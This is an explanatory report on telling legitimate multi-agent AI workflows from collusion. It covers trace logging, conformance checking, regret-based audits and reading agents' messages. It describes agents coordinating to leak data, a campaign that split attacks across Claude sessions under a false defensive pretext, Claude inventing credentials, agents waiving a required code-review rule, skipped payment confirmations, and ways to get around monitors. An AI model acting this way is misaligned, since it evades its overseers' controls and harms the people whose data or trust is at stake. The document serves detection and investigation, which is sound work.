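# Distinguishing Benign Multi-Agent Workflows from Collusion

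## The same actions, three explanations

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work in the same environment, often on parts of one task. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, usually over many steps, such as reading files, running code, changing settings and sending messages. Companies use these systems for software, customer support and data handling, and most of what the agents do together is ordinary teamwork. Occasionally, several actions that each look routine do harm in combination. An investigator then has to work out whether people designed the sequence for a legitimate purpose, whether it arose by accident from agents reacting separately, or whether the agents, or someone directing them, coordinated the steps to reach that outcome. Researchers often call the last possibility collusion, a word that economists, lawyers and AI researchers define differently.

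### Three agents and a customer database

Suppose a company runs three agents overnight. Agent A maintains databases, agent B manages permissions, and agent C exchanges files with outside firms. One night, A copies customer records to a staging folder, which holds files before they are transferred elsewhere. Half an hour later, B gives more accounts, including C's, permission to read that folder. Towards morning, C archives the contents and sends the archive to an address outside the company. Each agent had permission for what it did, and no alarm went off. A security analyst later finds the customer records on a server the company does not own.

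The analyst starts from the trace, the record of what the agents did, read and wrote, with times and permissions if the system keeps them. Suppose for now that the trace contains only the three actions. Several quite different histories could have produced it.

In one explanation, the company is moving its customer database to a new hosting provider. An engineer wrote a workflow in which A stages the records, B opens the folder to the transfer account, and C ships the archive to an address that belongs to the provider. A manager approved the plan. The agents' actions fit together because the engineer designed them to. The analyst may still find a problem, since a sequence with a legitimate purpose can be harmful. For example, the engineer may have exported more fields than the provider needs.

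In another explanation, each agent did its own job and the records got out by accident. A developer filed a ticket asking for realistic data to reproduce a billing fault, and A copied some records into a new folder in the staging area. A backup job then failed on that folder with a permission error. B, which handles such errors, widened access until the error stopped. C has a standing job that sends an outside contractor any new file it can read in the staging area. B's change let C read the copied records, so C sent them.

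The agents may instead have coordinated deliberately. In that case, A chose that folder because B could open it, B opened it because C needed to read it, and C sent the archive to an address the company has no dealings with. A planted instruction or a badly specified goal could have prompted this, and the coordination would be deliberate either way.

There is also a mixed case, which often causes confusion. An employee who wants to steal the records splits the job into three requests, each plausible on its own, and gives one to each agent. The request to A is presented as preparing test data, the one to B as repairing a permission, and the one to C as making a routine delivery. No agent has information about the whole plan. The employee deliberately coordinated the steps, but the agents did not collude. An analyst who reads only the agents' messages could correctly clear all three agents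 and miss the theft.

Each version depends on the routes between the agents. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can reach another, and it is sanctioned if the designers intended that use. The ticket queue, the error log and the staging folder are channels, just as a chat window is. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct channels, where one agent sends information to another, from indirect ones, where the information travels through intermediaries. It also distinguishes having a channel from using it, because agents may have a channel open and never send anything through it. In the accident, B and C exchanged no messages, yet B's change determined what C could read.

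### Influence, authorisation and aim

People who argue about cases like this tend to treat three questions as one: whether the agents influenced one another, whether someone with the authority to approve the outcome did so, and whether anyone intended it. The combination of answers differs among the four histories.

| What happened | Influence between agents | Authorised outcome | Someone aimed at it |
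|---|---|---|---|
| Planned migration | Yes, throughout | Yes | Yes, the people who planned it |
| Separate reactions to tickets and errors | Some, through the folder and its permissions | No | No |
| Joint plan by the agents | Yes | No | Yes, the agents |
| One person splits the task | Perhaps none | No | Yes, that person |

Influence is probably the easiest of the three to measure, but it is a poor guide to wrongdoing. A well-run migration may involve more messages, tighter timing and more mutual adjustment than a clumsy plot. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers train agents to coordinate on coding jobs too large for any one of them. It argues that wanted and unwanted coordination are so similar in structure that it will be hard to teach agents one without the other. A detector that measures only how closely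 agents work together should therefore flag the best teams most often. A lack of influence doesn't rule out wrongdoing either, as the mixed case shows.

The planned migration and the joint plan are alike in influence and aim, and differ only in authorisation. The evidence for that is in change orders, contracts and the memory of whoever approved the work, not in the agents' behaviour.

Aim is the hardest to establish. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, list two open challenges that bear on it. The "boundary problem" is telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion, and the "attribution problem" is tracing coordination to particular agents. They think it nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent intended to coordinate or stumbled into a rewarding state. An investigator can still work with a weaker notion of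 aim than human intention. If the agents were trying to get the records out, they should have looked for another way to the same address once the folder was closed. If they were answering tickets, A should have finished its ticket and C should have had nothing to send.

An accident can harm customers as much as a joint plan can, but it calls for a different remedy. After an accident, the company repairs a permission rule and a standing job, whereas a joint plan gives it reason to distrust the agents themselves, including on tasks unrelated to customer data.

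### What people mean by collusion

Which of these histories count as collusion depends on the definition used. In their review of the economics of collusion, Chassang and Ortner write that game theory, industrial economics and law define the word in related but different ways, which makes discussion between the fields delicate. AI research has added several more definitions.

The most formal comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, who set out to define collusion between learning agents in general. They start from the everyday idea, which Rose and colleagues summarise as a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the parties at someone else's expense. Then they drop the secrecy and the intention, on the grounds that the harm is there with or without them and that artificial systems may not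 have intentions. What remains is a comparison of payoffs. Let π be a baseline joint policy, meaning a full account of how every agent acts in every situation, and let π′ be another. Write Uᵢ(π) for the total reward that agent i can expect under π. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, no agent is both, and

- Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j,
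- Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

The example of the three agents shows the limits of this definition. Suppose each agent earns reward for closing tickets, and the baseline policy is to ask a person before touching customer data. In the accident, all three close more tickets than they would have under the baseline, and the customers lose. This counts as weak collusion even though there was no plan. If the agents had planned the export but gained no reward from it, the definition would not apply. The customers count as victims only if whoever built the model included them as players.

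Rose and colleagues raise similar objections. They doubt that language models have coherent utilities, and they note that the party harmed may be outside the system, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents attacked it in 2026. Agents may also change roles as events unfold. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* adds that anyone can claim to be the victim. When an AI monitor catches an agent attacking a data centre and a human shuts the agent down, the monitor and the human gain and the agent loses, so by the payoff test they have colluded against the agent.

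Rose and colleagues' own definition has three parts. The members of a group communicate, possibly through intermediaries or by watching one another's past actions; they take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, regards as harmful; and the communication causes the actions, so that without it the agents would have acted otherwise. Checking the causal part requires rerunning the system, which is not always possible, so in practice they accept correlation between the messages and the actions. This definition drops utilities and brings back influence. It leaves out aim, and it relies on someone labeling each agent's action as harmful or not. The analyst in the customer-records example cannot do this, because copying, opening and sending are all permitted and normal.

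Economists use a narrower definition. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices above the competitive level and punish it for undercutting. High prices alone do not qualify, because a government price floor would produce those too. Harrington gives an example with two firms. If both charge a low price, each earns 2. If both charge a high price, each earns 4. If one undercuts the other, it earns 6 and its rival earns 1. Undercutting therefore earns a firm 2 more today, but if its rival responds by charging the low price permanently, the firm earns 2 less in every later period. The threat of this response keeps prices high as long as each firm values next period's profit at least half as much as today's. This is the usual model of tacit collusion, in which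 the firms' reactions to each other keep prices high without communication or an explicit agreement.

That definition is useful because it names a mechanism that an investigator can look for, but it doesn't cover harm that arises in other ways. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reviews several results in which pricing programs reach high prices because of how they learn, including one in which the programs have no means of punishing a rival. The definition also fits one-time events badly. C sends the archive only once, so A has no later round in which it could punish C for not sending it.

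Lawyers look at how the parties came to act as they did. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on cartels, the offence is an agreement to limit competition, which the Supreme Court has described as, among other things, a "meeting of minds". Harrington stresses the odd consequence that collusion in the economist's sense is legal and only certain ways of reaching it are illegal. Courts ask for evidence that tends to exclude independent action. In practice they nearly always want some sign that the firms communicated, because nobody can observe a manager's reasons for raising a price. The legal definition therefore omits tacit collusion almost entirely. Harrington argues that it also omits the case where two managers each adopt a learning program without knowing about the other's, and prices rise.

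The lawyer's test works less well for AI agents than for rival firms. Rival firms have few good reasons to discuss future prices, so a message between them about prices is strong evidence of collusion. Agents in a workflow are supposed to exchange messages constantly, so the fact that they communicated is much weaker evidence.

Some AI researchers keep secrecy in the definition. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as agents secretly coordinating, through messages or tacitly, in ways that depart from the designer's rules and benefit themselves at others' expense. One commenter on the LessWrong post also holds that collusion means secret agreement. The post's author replies that friends who secretly plan a surprise party have not colluded, and that people readily spoke of collusion in the 2026 OpenAI incident although a report on it found little sign of agents trying to evade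 human detection. Requiring secrecy would also mean that A, B and C in the customer-records example had not colluded if they had written their plan in the ticket queue, where any employee could have read it but none did.

That leaves the broadest usage, collusion as cooperation that somebody does not want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it this way, listing collusion beside miscoordination and conflict as a way for multi-agent systems to fail. But what counts as "unwanted" can change with the speaker or with hindsight. *Colosseum* (2026) addresses this by fixing the system's intended objective in advance and calling it collusion when a coalition of agents steers away from it, which also makes the harm measurable. Similarly, this report will use collusion to mean coordination among agents towards an outcome that the people they answer to did not authorise. This definition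 has problems too, since companies are often vague about who may authorise what. But it rightly excludes the accident and the mixed case, and it gives the analyst two separate things to look for, coordination and a missing authorisation.

### What makes something evidence

Harrington describes a pattern that looks suspicious but can be weak evidence of collusion. One of two sellers raises its price, the other soon matches it, and this happens repeatedly. The sellers may be colluding, with each increase serving as an invitation that the other accepts. Or they may buy from the same wholesaler, whose price keeps rising, as happens with petrol stations when crude oil becomes more expensive. We would expect matching increases in either case, so seeing another fifty hardly helps distinguish them. An increase in a month when wholesale costs didn't change does help, because it is likely if the sellers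 are colluding and unlikely if they are passing on costs.

Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. At a ratio of 1, the evidence does not help choose between them, however alarming it looks. As Rose and colleagues note, the Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that when both explanations give definite probabilities to every possible observation, a test that sets a threshold on this ratio misses as few real cases as any test with the same rate of false alarms.

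The three actions in the customer-records trace have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for any pair of explanations, because all three explanations include them. Other evidence could distinguish between some explanations, but usually not all of them. Messages in which A and C discuss the transfer beforehand are improbable if the agents were reacting separately to tickets, but both a migration team and a conspiracy would exchange them. A change order dated a month earlier that includes the outside address would be expected in a planned migration and surprising under either of the other two explanations, so it wouldn't help distinguish between those two.

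## Reconstructing the sequence and comparing it with the intended workflow

### What a usable trace contains

The three actions in the customer-records example fit every explanation, so the analyst needs a fuller trace. For each action, it should show who took it, on whose instruction, what the agent had read beforehand and which permission allowed it. The table lists the instruction or reading that might have prompted each action.

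| Action | Planned migration | Separate reactions | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copies the records | Step 1 of the migration plan | Ticket about a billing fault | Message from B naming a folder it can open |
| B widens access | Step 2 of the same plan | Permission error from the backup job | Request from C |
| C sends the archive | Step 3 of the same plan | Standing job for new files | Message from A with the outside address |

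Entries like these separate the explanations well. They would also expose the employee who split a theft into three requests, as long as the employee sent all three under one name. But many systems don't record such entries. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools usually capture the inputs and outputs of each step. Far fewer capture the permission behind an action or the agent's stated reasoning, and the tools record links between agents inconsistently. A log may describe A's and C's actions in detail but omit that C was reacting to a file A had made.

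Provenance records are meant to supply those links by showing where a piece of data came from, what changed it and who was responsible. The usual format is *PROV DM*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three building blocks, according to the documentation of prov, a software package for the format. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, bears some responsibility for an activity. Relations join these into a graph. One relation listed by Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, is delegation, which can show on whose behalf an agent acted.

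The standard predates today's AI agents. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover prompts, responses, tool calls and the model behind each response. The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the print settings layer by layer. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. With the graph, an engineer can start from a bad layer and work back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, or start from a bad decision and list everything it affected. An analyst of the customer-records case would want to trace back from the archive to the ticket or the message, and forward from B's permission change to every agent that later relied on it.

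Distributed tracing finds the same links through the running software. Each operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, leaves a span, which is a record with start and end times, an identifier for the whole job and an identifier for the operation that triggered it. When one agent hands work to another, the job's identifier is passed along with the request, and an analyst can later arrange all the spans as a tree. The *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, set out how to fill in these records for AI agents. OpenTelemetry's formats for AI are new, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* have the status "Development".

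A tree of spans would capture the migration, in which one job calls A, B and C in turn, but it would miss the accident, because B handed no work to C and only the folder's permissions linked them. To record that link, the provenance graph has to include the folder's access list as an entity, so that B's change produces a new version of the list and C's read uses that version. Few people would think to set this up before an incident.

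Even a complete graph of what fed into what may not explain why an agent chose one path over another. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) separates records of inputs from records of the reasons for a choice, and argues that systems should log the reasons explicitly whenever a model's output changes what happens next. Without that log, the graph can show that B had received both a permission error and a message from C when it widened access, but not which one B was acting on. Finding out usually requires a rerun with one of the two removed.

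Some tools fill the gap by having a language model reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent never produced this reasoning, so an analyst shouldn't treat it as B's own account of what it was trying to do. They also warn about merging logs from different systems, because two entries may have the same label but different meanings after conversion to a common format. Unsynchronized clocks can also put events in the wrong order. B widened access half an hour after A copied the records, but if B's clock is forty minutes slow, the merged trace puts B's change ten minutes before A's copy, and B seems to have prepared the folder in advance.

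### Joining sessions from different accounts

All this assumes the analyst already knows which sessions belong together. If the employee who split the theft had used three accounts, nothing in the instruction fields would connect them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a similar but much larger operation that year. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's software used Claude, Anthropic's model, to break the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude sessions. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and that it was doing defensive testing.

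This is a real example of the mixed case, though it is less clear-cut than the employee with three requests. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, which Anthropic estimated was 10 to 20% of the work. Claude did the rest, including much of dividing the work into tasks, and the operators' software carried results from one session to the next. The sessions therefore influenced one another, but the plan belonged to the people. According to Anthropic, the sessions that carried out the individual tasks lacked the wider malicious context.

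Anthropic detected the operation because its activity was sustained, then spent ten days working out how far it extended, banning accounts as it identified them. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, faster than any person could, which pointed to automation. Claude's own statements were less reliable evidence because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, including login details that didn't work. If an agent claims in a trace to have obtained something, an investigator should therefore check the result the tool returned before believing it.

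Ten days is too slow to stop an attack in progress. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) presents a monitor that tries to combine evidence as it arrives. An ordinary monitor is a language model that reads one session and judges whether it is harmful. In the paper's experiments, a coordinating model split security exercises among agents in separate sessions. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks. It caught nearly all attacks that split a task within a single session.

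Their own monitor starts with the same kind of judgement and adds a memory:

1. A language model reads each new request with its session and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second program turns the session into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster of sessions. It adds the session to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious sessions, whichever accounts they came from.
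4. If the request scores high, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold, another language model reads the suspicious sessions side by side and decides whether to refuse the request.

Because the threshold applies to the sum, several mildly suspicious sessions can together trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. The monitor stays fast because it compares each session with cluster averages instead of with every earlier session, and about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

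Brown and colleagues mixed 50 split tasks into ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, with either 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. They counted a task as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. At 10 to 1, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of the tasks while wrongly refusing 2.4 to 3.1% of benign conversations, and an ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar rate of wrong refusals. At 100 to 1, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, with each wrongly refusing about 1.5%. The new monitor also allowed about 30% fewer harmful steps before its first refusal.

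Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The catch rates above don't show this clearly, since the gap is about as wide at 100 to 1 as at 10 to 1 and the wrong-refusal rates differ. The narrowing makes sense, though, because more ordinary traffic means more innocent sessions that happen to resemble part of an attack. The traffic was simulated, and the same group planned both the attacks and the defence, but they also had six people with full knowledge of the monitor attack it for two months. This exposed two weaknesses, which the group then reduced. They say a determined attacker can still get parts of a task through.

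The monitor mainly helps the analyst determine whether several sessions are parts of one harmful project. It doesn't show whether the agents planned the project or a person split it up, since the pieces would look alike either way. It may also flag authorised work. A company's own security team may divide a legitimate test among several agents, and Brown and colleagues tell their second judge that its policy is deliberately strict and may block legitimate defensive work. The judge also treats repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. That is reasonable for attackers who reuse their material, but many unconnected users following the same online tutorial will also produce similar sessions.

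### How many alarms are false

A monitor that examines groups of sessions has a very large number of them to check, and nearly all are innocent. Suppose it examines 1,000,000 groups, 100 of them harmful, and it catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- True alarms: 0.80 × 100 = 80
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,079 alarms are real. Reviewing them all at fifteen minutes each would take one analyst about 2,500 hours, well over a year's work, and would still miss the 20 harmful groups that triggered no alarm.

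The monitor in this example is 80 times as likely to raise an alarm for a harmful group as for a harmless one, which is a strong likelihood ratio. But before the alarm, the odds that a given group was harmful were about 1 to 10,000, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 125. The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from Brown and colleagues' test, where even the harder setting had one harmful conversation for every 100 benign ones. Harmful conversations could easily be a hundred times rarer in a large provider's traffic.

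A second check helps a good deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose we run the 10,079 alarms through another test with the same error rates. If its errors are independent, it keeps 64 of the true alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so an alarm that passes both tests is real about 39% of the time. But if both tests are language models reading the same messages, the second will tend to be wrong about the same groups as the first, and the improvement could be much smaller. A change order or a record of who owns the outside address is more likely to correct the first test's errors because it comes from a source other than the messages.

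### Checking the trace against a declared process

Once the analyst has a linked sequence, the next step is to compare it with what the agents were supposed to do. Researchers who study business processes call this conformance checking. *M2-PALE* (2026) describes it as comparing a model of a process with a log of real events to find where they differ. The fit is perfect if the model can replay every recorded sequence from start to finish.

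A process usually allows more than one correct sequence. *COVENANT* (2026), which deals with workflows written in ordinary language, therefore defines a workflow by the set of all traces it permits. An execution is aligned if its trace is in that set. For example, the migration plan might let A copy the records in one batch or in five, but it wouldn't let C send them to an address that the hosting provider doesn't own.

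Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, applied the idea to teams of agents that process payments. They wrote down the expected order of handoffs between agents and compared it with the actual order, one handoff at a time. The expected payment has 10 handoffs, including a return to an earlier agent so that the customer can confirm the purchase. Some runs skipped the confirmation and had only 8 handoffs, all of them expected ones. Such a run contains 8 of the 10 expected handoffs, so its recall is 80%. All 8 of its own handoffs belong in the process, so its precision is 100%. The score combines the two as

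2 × (0.80 × 1.00) / (0.80 + 1.00) = 88.9%.

The payment went through, so the run would have received full marks for task success. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models and found that 10 skipped the confirmation at least sometimes. They call the omission systematic, which is true of its form but could mislead readers about its frequency. GPT-4.1 scored 99.96% on the payment scenario, which works out to about four or five skipped confirmations in 1,250 runs. But every hidden deviation was the same shortcut, and it occurred when the customer used a direct phrase such as "Process my payment". The ten models had no contact with one another. If several agents in one company made the same unauthorised omission, an observer might suspect an arrangement between them, but the wording of the request would be a better explanation.

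Other tools check more than the order of steps. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write the rules of a procedure in a formal logic of time, which can express requirements such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Each rule has a weight, and a trace's compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Suppose the migration plan has four rules. The archive must go to the provider's address (weight 4), only the transfer account may have access to the folder (3), B must wait until A has finished (2), and C must send the archive only once (1). In the example, B gave access to several accounts, so the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the address is also wrong, the score drops to 0.3. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that somebody has to choose the weights and that the choice strongly affects the score. For an investigation, the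 list of broken rules is more useful than the score, because an engineer's carelessness often explains an overly broad permission but less easily explains a wrong address.

These methods need a declared process, which many companies don't have. One substitute is to take the rules from the agents' own instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that does this and checks traces against the rules. On 424 customer-service traces, it found violations that a check of the final result had missed. However, each agent's prompt covers only its own job, so A, B and C may all obey their instructions on the night that the records leave the company. Another substitute is to learn the normal process from past behaviour. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this by building a compact map of which step usually follows which. Such a map includes a long-running leak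 as normal behaviour, and checks against it flag a migration that happens once a decade.

An approved plan that matches the trace is good evidence of design. How strongly a missing plan counts against design depends on how well the company keeps records. Suppose it writes down 95% of its migrations in advance. A missing plan then has a probability of 5% if the traced activity was a migration and nearly 100% if it wasn't, which is a likelihood ratio of about 20 against design. If the company writes down only half of its migrations, the ratio is about 2, and the analyst should ask the engineers.

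The method is much less useful for telling an accident from a joint plan, because in both cases each agent may have followed the rules for its own job.

### Measuring the departure from an intended goal

Sometimes the agents have a goal but no fixed procedure to compare their actions with. Engineers who let six agents divide up a list of tickets don't mind which agent takes which ticket, so long as the work gets done well. *Colosseum*, a framework by Nakamura and colleagues for auditing agents in this situation, measures results instead of steps.

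It starts from the nominal objective, a formula written in advance that gives every possible combination of the agents' choices a score. In the ticket environment, the score rises when agents take more tickets and more urgent ones. It falls with the cost of the work, which is higher for an agent without the right skills, and it falls again when two agents claim the same ticket. The agents discuss the work for several rounds and then each picks a ticket. If x is the combination they pick and x\* is the best one available, the overall regret is

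F(x\*) − F(x),

where F is the nominal objective. It shows how much the team as a whole lost. Where nobody can compute the best combination, *Colosseum* uses the result of the same system in normal operation as the reference.

A team can do badly because its members are incompetent, so overall regret is weak evidence of collusion. The framework also calculates each agent's regret, which is how much more that agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive number means the insiders did better, relative to their options, than everyone else.

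Suppose that A and B are the suspected coalition and that C and D are the rest of the team.

| Agent | Earned | Best it could have earned by switching | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (inside) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B (inside) | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| C (outside) | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| D (outside) | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The insiders' average regret is 1 and the outsiders' is 4, so the coalition advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. C and D both passed over better tickets that were still available, perhaps because A and B talked them out of it. If the best combination would have earned the team 33, the overall regret is 33 − 26 = 7.

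The example also shows what the measure can miss. Suppose that A and B take the two best tickets, and C and D pick the best of what remains. If the penalty for claiming a taken ticket is large, C and D could not have done better by switching, so their regret is zero and the coalition advantage is zero or below. The measure can also miss a coalition that tries to do damage regardless of its own reward. In *Colosseum*'s hospital environment, agents instructed to hurt the team at their own expense raised the overall regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, from below 0.1 to between 0.16 and 0.3 when one of them controlled the shared supplies. Their own rewards also fell, so the coalition advantage is not a suitable measure for detecting this kind of sabotage.

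A low coalition advantage doesn't clear the agents either, because they may have tried to collude and failed. *Colosseum* describes "collusion on paper", in which agents agree in their messages to favour each other and then choose actions that don't. In one test with the model Kimi K2, the colluding agents gained little even when they could choose first and had better options available. The framework therefore also has a language model read the conversation and rate it for collusion from 0 to 5.

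### Giving two agents a private channel

The best-known experiment in *Colosseum* tests whether agents collude without being told to. In the control condition, all the agents talk on one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also get a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others. In a third condition, the two agents have the private channel and an instruction to maximise their combined reward. Nakamura and colleagues ran the experiment on 19 models.

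| Change from the control condition | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 57.89% (11 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Models whose judge score rose by 1 point or more | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

According to the paper's abstract, most models show a propensity to collude when they have a private channel. For the agents' actions, the evidence is that the coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models (57.89%), which is weaker evidence than it looks. If the private channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would rise in 11 or more models 32% of the time. It would rise in 15 or more, as it did for the prompted agents, only about 1% of the time.

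Counting rises and falls ignores their size, so it could miss an effect. An appendix to *Colosseum* reports a test that uses the sizes, comparing each model with itself on the same ten problem set-ups. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.248), and a rise at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the private channel had no effect. The judge score rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), which is very unlikely to be chance. The private channel changed what agents wrote to one another, but there is no good evidence across the 19 models that it changed what they did.

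The rise in the judge score also needs careful interpretation. On the simplest of the three rating scales behind it, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a conversation can gain half a point and still be ordinary teamwork. In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and proposes avoiding duplicates, as a good colleague would.

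Nakamura and colleagues then tested one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 set-ups instead of ten. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30, p-value about 0.02). They chose this model because its rise in the first round was large, and they rightly call the result exploratory. Among 19 models, a few will have large rises by luck, and if the first ten set-ups are part of the 50, the new average still includes some of that luck. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment on fresh set-ups, and perhaps on other models, before anyone relies on it.

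*Colosseum* acknowledges a further weakness in the design. A private channel lets two agents exchange more messages as well as keep them secret, and the extra communication alone may improve their choices. A fourth condition, in which the same two agents got an extra channel that everyone else could read, would help separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

For an investigator, the most serious limitation is that the framework assumes the auditor already knows who is in the coalition. In the experiment, the researchers put the two agents on the private channel themselves. After a real incident, the analyst would have to try different groupings. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and if each pair has a 5% chance of showing a large coalition advantage by luck, nine or ten innocent pairs will show one. There are over a million possible groups of two or more, so false alarms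 become a problem again. It would be safer to choose the suspected group from other evidence, such as the links in the trace, and only then calculate its advantage.

The framework also requires a formula for what the agents were meant to achieve, and a task in which each agent makes a single choice and the analyst can calculate the score for every alternative. *Colosseum*'s environments are designed to meet these requirements. The company in the customer-records example has only three job descriptions and a rule that customer data should stay private. Someone could write a formula that rewards closed tickets and subtracts a large amount for leaked records, but it would give the accident and the joint plan the same overall regret, because the same records leaked in both.

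## Reading what the agents say to each other

When the agents' actions fit every explanation, their messages can help tell the explanations apart. If B widened access because C asked it to, the trace probably contains the request, which neither the declared process nor a regret formula would have revealed.

### From an explicit plan to mere contact

The table ranks five kinds of message evidence from strongest to weakest, with a short invented exchange for each. An honest team and a colluding team could both send any of these messages.

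| Evidence | Invented messages | Innocent if | Collusive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit plan | A tells the others, "I copy the records, B opens the folder, C sends them by six." B answers, "Clear." | An engineer wrote the plan and a manager approved it | The agents made the plan themselves and nobody approved it |
| Assignment and acceptance | C asks B, "Can you let me read the staging folder?" B answers, "Done." | The migration requires it | C wants to take the records |
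| Acknowledged limit | A tells C, "Customer records can't leave the company." C answers, "This time they can." | The privacy team granted an exception | Nobody did |
| Concealment | B tells A, "Keep this out of the ticket queue." A answers, "Agreed." | Outside contractors can read the queue | The agents' managers can read the queue |
| Mere contact | A tells C, "Folder's ready." C answers, "Thanks." | It is a routine handoff | It is the signal to start |

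An explicit plan is the strongest evidence because it specifies the outcome and each agent's part. The analyst can compare it with what the agents did afterwards and with what the company approved. An accepted request is weaker evidence because it may cover only one step, and agent B can open a folder for agent C without knowing what C will do with it.

An invitation to collude is poor evidence against the agent that receives it until that agent accepts it or acts on it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees in which some agents were invited to join a secret scheme. In one version, the prompt left the decision to the agents, and 1,802 joined while 560 refused. Agents may also accept and then fail to follow through, which *Colosseum* describes as "collusion on paper".

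The ranking changes once the analyst has ruled out an accident and must decide between a planned migration and collusion. Agents would write plans and assign tasks in either case, so those messages hardly help. A message in which an agent says it is breaking a rule helps more, because an agent working on a migration rarely has reason to say that. Concealment also helps, but less, since agents that handle passwords and personal data often have instructions to keep them out of shared channels. The analyst should find out who the agents were hiding something from, and who told them to.

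Contact alone is weak evidence of collusion in a workflow built on messages. Suppose B and C exchange messages on 98% of ordinary nights and on every night when they are colluding. The likelihood ratio for collusion, given that they exchanged messages, is then 100/98, or about 1.02.

Agents can also reach an unauthorised outcome without writing any plan. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code under a rule that they could accept work only after reading its complete log. The logs were always too large to send through the channel between them, so the rule required a rejection every time, but the reward usually favoured acceptance. Some pairs of DeepSeek and Gemini agents agreed in their chat to waive the rule. Pairs running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna never did, yet once the habit had formed, both agents accepted in 83% of episodes. Cahyono counts this as collusion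 because of what the agents did. But the reward pushed both agents towards accepting, so someone reading only the chat couldn't tell whether they had a tacit arrangement or had each responded to the reward separately.

### Who wrote to whom, and when

Even without the content of the messages, an analyst may be able to see from the trace who wrote to whom, when the recipient opened the message and what it did next. If A and C had never been in contact before and exchanged nine messages on the night of the leak, somebody should find out why. They may have been colluding, but a new ticket could just as easily have put them in contact.

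Analysts can easily overrate timing as evidence that an agent is responding to a message. Suppose B opens 48 messages in an eight-hour shift, and the analyst counts any action B takes within two minutes after opening a message as a response. Those two-minute windows cover up to 96 of the 480 minutes, so as many as 20% of B's actions would look like responses by chance.

The order of events is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If C sent the archive before it opened A's message with the address, that message can't have prompted the transfer. But if C opened the message first, the message still may not have prompted it. A language model often receives the whole earlier conversation as input each time it acts, so it has read nearly every earlier message before nearly every action.

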